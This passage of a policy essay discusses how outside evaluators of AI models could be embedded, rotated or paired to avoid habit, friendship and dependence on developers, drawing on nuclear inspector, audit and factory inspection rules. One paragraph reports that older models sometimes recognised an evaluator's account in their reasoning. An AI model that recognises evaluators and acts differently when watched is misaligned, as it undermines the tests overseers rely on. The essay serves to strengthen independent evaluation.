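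The NRC has other safeguards besides the time limit. Under the NRC (2026) policy for reactors, plants with one or two reactors normally have two resident inspectors, and those with three reactors have three. Inspectors shouldn't normally return to a former plant, though a regional head can make an exception once they have spent at least four years elsewhere. A successor can arrive up to 12 months before the previous inspector leaves. Managers also review each inspector's objectivity every year. The NRC counts both favouritism and hostility towards a plant as a loss of objectivity, and AI evaluators who have had a long quarrel with a developer may need the same check.

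The NRC's manual chapter *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* also requires resident and senior resident inspectors to spend at least one week of each calendar year inspecting at another site. They can join a team inspection there or visit the site where they serve as backup. The rule does not cover specialists who travel to plants from regional offices. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) sets the same minimum for resident inspectors at the fuel facilities that handle the most sensitive nuclear material. With a supervisor's approval, they can spend the week at a reactor instead.

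A week is about 2% of the year, and the NRC measures whether inspectors make the visit, not whether they notice more afterwards. It counts compliance by post, and a post automatically passes in any year when a new person takes it, according to NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics and Data Trending* (2023). The measure was rated red for 2025, which under the 2023 criteria means that at least six posts missed the requirement. In *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, Aird (2026) attributes the rating to the government shutdown late that year and expects a return to green in 2026. Visits meant to keep people fresh are apparently among the first activities dropped when time is short.

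### Evaluators with a desk at the developer

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Amodei wanted them partly to verify that companies were keeping a promise to slow down.

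The Hugging Face attack and the GPT-4o update are both reasons to give evaluators such access. An outsider who saw only finished products would never have tested the model behind most of the attack, and one who read only the final scores wouldn't have heard about the testers' unease over GPT-4o.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors most need access to people. He told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is no more useful than giving them none. But he expects a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff to make criticism harder, because "the staffers become almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that outsiders gradually adopt the company's outlook even if nobody pressures them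 to.

Neither Chiodo nor Edwards offers data on embedded AI evaluators, and hardly any such data could exist yet. Their concern is plausible but hard to address, because the conversations that keep an embedded evaluator well informed also lead to friendship. Meeting staff only in formal interviews would reduce this danger but also make the evaluator less likely to hear about a tester's unease.

The right to publish is also disputed. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from a report, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. However, a report on how to get round a model's biological safeguards could be dangerous, so some redaction seems unavoidable. A developer could limit abuse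 of redaction by letting an outside party see the full version and state publicly whether the cuts changed the conclusion.

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks developers to meet five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent, keep editorial control and never receive payment that depends on their findings.
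- Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they can publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only for a limited time and for a short list of reasons.
- The company can't retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, and their funding is secure even then.
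- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

The forum accepts redactions to protect intellectual property, security, privacy and public safety, so it is closer to Amodei than to Chiodo on that point. It goes further than the reported proposal by setting a time limit. It also cites AEF-1, a standard set of terms that a few evaluators have begun to use, and says that far more work is needed to make embedded evaluation effective.

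The five conditions deal mainly with pressure from the company. None of them limits how long an evaluator may stay or how many models in a row the same person may assess. Requiring several organisations to take part would help against complacency only if they examine some of the same risks. If one organisation always covers biology and another always covers hacking, each part of the assessment is still done by a single group that is already familiar with it.

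Financial audit law limits repeat engagements. In the United States, the lead and review partners must each step down after five consecutive years and stay away for another five, although the audit firm can keep the client indefinitely. European Union law also requires most listed companies to change their audit firm, normally after ten years, with extensions in some cases. Time limits would have to be much shorter to restrict repetition in AI evaluation, because an evaluator could assess about 68 models in five years at one release every 27 days.

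A developer's models could also come to recognise an evaluator who has published prominent reports on them for years. Jacob Steinhardt leads Transluce, the group that tested how Claude treats different users. He told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the user, but that this is no longer visible in newer models. Replacing the evaluator would help for a while, but running some tests under ordinary accounts costs much less.

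### Habit, friendship, payment and access

Evaluators may report less than they should for several reasons, and changing the staff doesn't remove all of them. Habit makes evaluators look less carefully, and friendship makes it unpleasant to embarrass people they like. Evaluators paid by the developer may soften a report to keep the contract. Unpaid evaluators may do the same because a developer that dislikes the report could refuse them access to the next model.

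The field studies are much more useful for judging the effects of habit and friendship than the effects of depending on a developer for access. Restaurants and nuclear plants can't turn away an inspector for writing a harsh report, but most outside AI evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model before release. With a new model every few weeks, a refusal would hurt them almost immediately. The audit study is more relevant to payment, because companies pay their auditors. Fees rose during a partner's stay, but quality did not decline on average. Outside checks on auditors may explain this result, and AI evaluators face fewer such checks.

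A team can sometimes tell habit from the other causes by keeping a dated copy of each evaluator's findings from before the developer sees them. If an evaluator finds 28 of 40 planted faults in one model and 20 in a later one of similar difficulty, that points to habit or tiredness. If the evaluator still finds 28, but the final report describes real problems more mildly than the first draft did and no new evidence explains the change, friendship or dependence is more likely. Developers also correct mistakes in drafts, so someone independent needs to read both versions and the reasons for each change.

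| Cause | Likely sign | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Evaluators find fewer planted faults and open fewer files | New people, alternating leads, varied work |
| Friendship | Findings become milder after informal talks with staff | A limit on each stay, a second team, an outside reader |
| Payment | Findings become milder before a contract is renewed | Money that the developer can't withdraw |
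| Fear of losing access | Evaluators avoid disputes before the next model arrives | Access guaranteed for several models, or by law |

Rotating evaluators within one organisation does little to reduce their dependence on the developer for payment and access. If a non-profit replaces the evaluator it assigns to a developer, the successor depends on the same contract and permission. Adding a second organisation doesn't help much either if the developer can dismiss both. It could make matters worse in some ways, since each would know that the developer had an alternative.

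It is easier to protect an evaluator's access through an agreement than through staffing. A developer could promise access to every model for the next 12 months, about 13 at the recent pace, and agree to explain any earlier termination publicly. The evaluator then couldn't lose access to the next model by writing a harsh report on the current one. The evaluator would still worry about renewal as the year ended, so the developer should decide on it well before the agreement expires and involve someone other than the team whose work is under review.

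Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay for assessments through a common fund. Philanthropy has covered some of the cost so far, but the plan describes it as too unpredictable to support the whole field. A common fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, but they would still depend on the industry, particularly if the companies' own association ran the fund, as the plan suggests it could at first. The fund would be more credible if people outside the companies chose the evaluators and set their pay.

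### Four ways to staff the next assessment

A manager who wants a fresh perspective can replace the whole team, alternate its leaders, add a second team or send evaluators elsewhere for a while. The staff time each option requires depends on how long newcomers take to learn the work. Suppose a developer has six evaluators who each work 46 weeks a year, or 276 weeks together, and a newcomer loses eight weeks of useful work while learning. With about 13 assessments a year, the options compare roughly as follows.

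| Design | Extra work each year | New experts needed | Knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all six every year | 48 weeks (17%) | 6 a year | Nearly all |
| Replace two of the six every year | 16 weeks (6%) | 2 a year | Some |
| Alternate two leads, with a week's handover each time | 13 weeks (5%) | 1, if the team has only one qualified lead | Little |
| Add a team of three for three models a year | 36 weeks (13%), plus 24 in the first year | 3 | None |
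| Send each evaluator elsewhere for a week | 6 weeks (2%) | None | None |

The figures are invented, and a longer learning period would make full rotation look much worse. If newcomers needed six months instead of eight weeks, replacing everyone each year would leave the developer with an inexperienced team for half of each year.

**Full rotation** deals with habit and friendship most thoroughly, but it requires more experts than the field probably has. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, because nobody can properly audit a role they don't understand. Replacing such a team every year would be very difficult. Full rotation makes sense if planted faults show that the whole team has become much less careful, or if the team has grown so close to the developer that outsiders no longer trust it.

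Replacing two people at a time is usually more practical. Each evaluator then stays for three years, and four people always know the earlier models. For large clients, audit firms often choose the next partner early to learn from the current one, and the data suggest that this reduces the extra work after the change. Evaluators can do the same, but the departing person will pass on opinions along with knowledge, so the newcomer should record some judgements first.

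**Alternating leads** means that one person leads the assessment of every other model. The factory study offers some evidence for it. Ball and colleagues tested one schedule in which no investigator inspected the same plant twice in a row and another in which no investigator ever returned to a plant. INFORMS reports that either schedule removed the problem. It estimates that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel, or $8,000 per recall avoided. This estimate is a projection from past inspections, not the result of a trial.

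In the appendix, each repeat visit straight after the same investigator's previous one was associated with a recall risk about 22% higher, and each repeat visit after a colleague's inspection with a risk about 40% lower. The second figure is surprising because it suggests that an investigator who returns after a gap does better than a newcomer. But it is based on only 423 visits, and the agency may have chosen those investigators for reasons the data didn't capture. Of those visits, 371 were second visits, so there is very little evidence on whether alternating keeps working for long. If two lead evaluators alternated and a new model arrived every 27 days, both would be on their third assessment within about four and a half months.

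For the same reason, alternating works only if the resting lead stays away from the assessment in between. Two people who read the same transcripts for every model and take turns signing the report would both develop the same habits. The resting lead can write fresh questions, plant faults or rerun tests on a stored reference model. Alternating suits a small team that can't hire many people and whose main problem is habit. It does little about friendship, since both leads keep working with the same staff.

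**Adding a second team** costs more than alternating but keeps the first team's knowledge. Comparing the two teams' findings also helps to estimate how many faults both missed. When companies changed audit firms, the new firms found more weaknesses in their clients but also did more work that the regulator faulted, which is a reason not to simply replace one organisation with another. If both teams work at the same time, the newcomers can look where the experienced team has stopped looking, and the experienced team can correct the newcomers' misunderstandings after both have recorded their findings.

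Few developers could afford a second team for every release. They should use one when a model is close to a risk threshold, when its training has changed a lot, or when the first team's conclusion relies heavily on an earlier model. They should also choose some ordinary releases at random. Otherwise, the first team will know that nobody will check its routine verdicts, where complacency is most likely. The second team should come from a different organisation if friendship is the concern, and it needs its own guarantee of access.

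**Exchange visits** are the cheapest design. An evaluator who spends a week testing another developer's models sees different faults and working methods, and may come back with questions that their own team wasn't asking. Competing companies often won't be able to do this because of trade secrets. An independent organisation that already works with several developers can arrange it more easily, and a developer can exchange people between its own biology and cybersecurity teams. A single week probably won't change an established habit, and the NRC's experience doesn't show whether it does. Exchange visits are best as a small addition for teams with too few experts to do anything else.

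A developer can test whether its own evaluators need replacing. For three releases in a row, it could give the same 40 planted faults to a returning group and to a group new to the lineage, after training the newcomers to use the tools. That gives 120 results per group, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference between finding 70% and 50% of the faults, if the results are roughly independent. The newcomers must be different people each time, because the original ones would be returning evaluators by the third model. If the returning group finds at least as many faults as the newcomers, its experience is worth keeping, and the money for replacing it would be better spent on access, time or a wider test suite.
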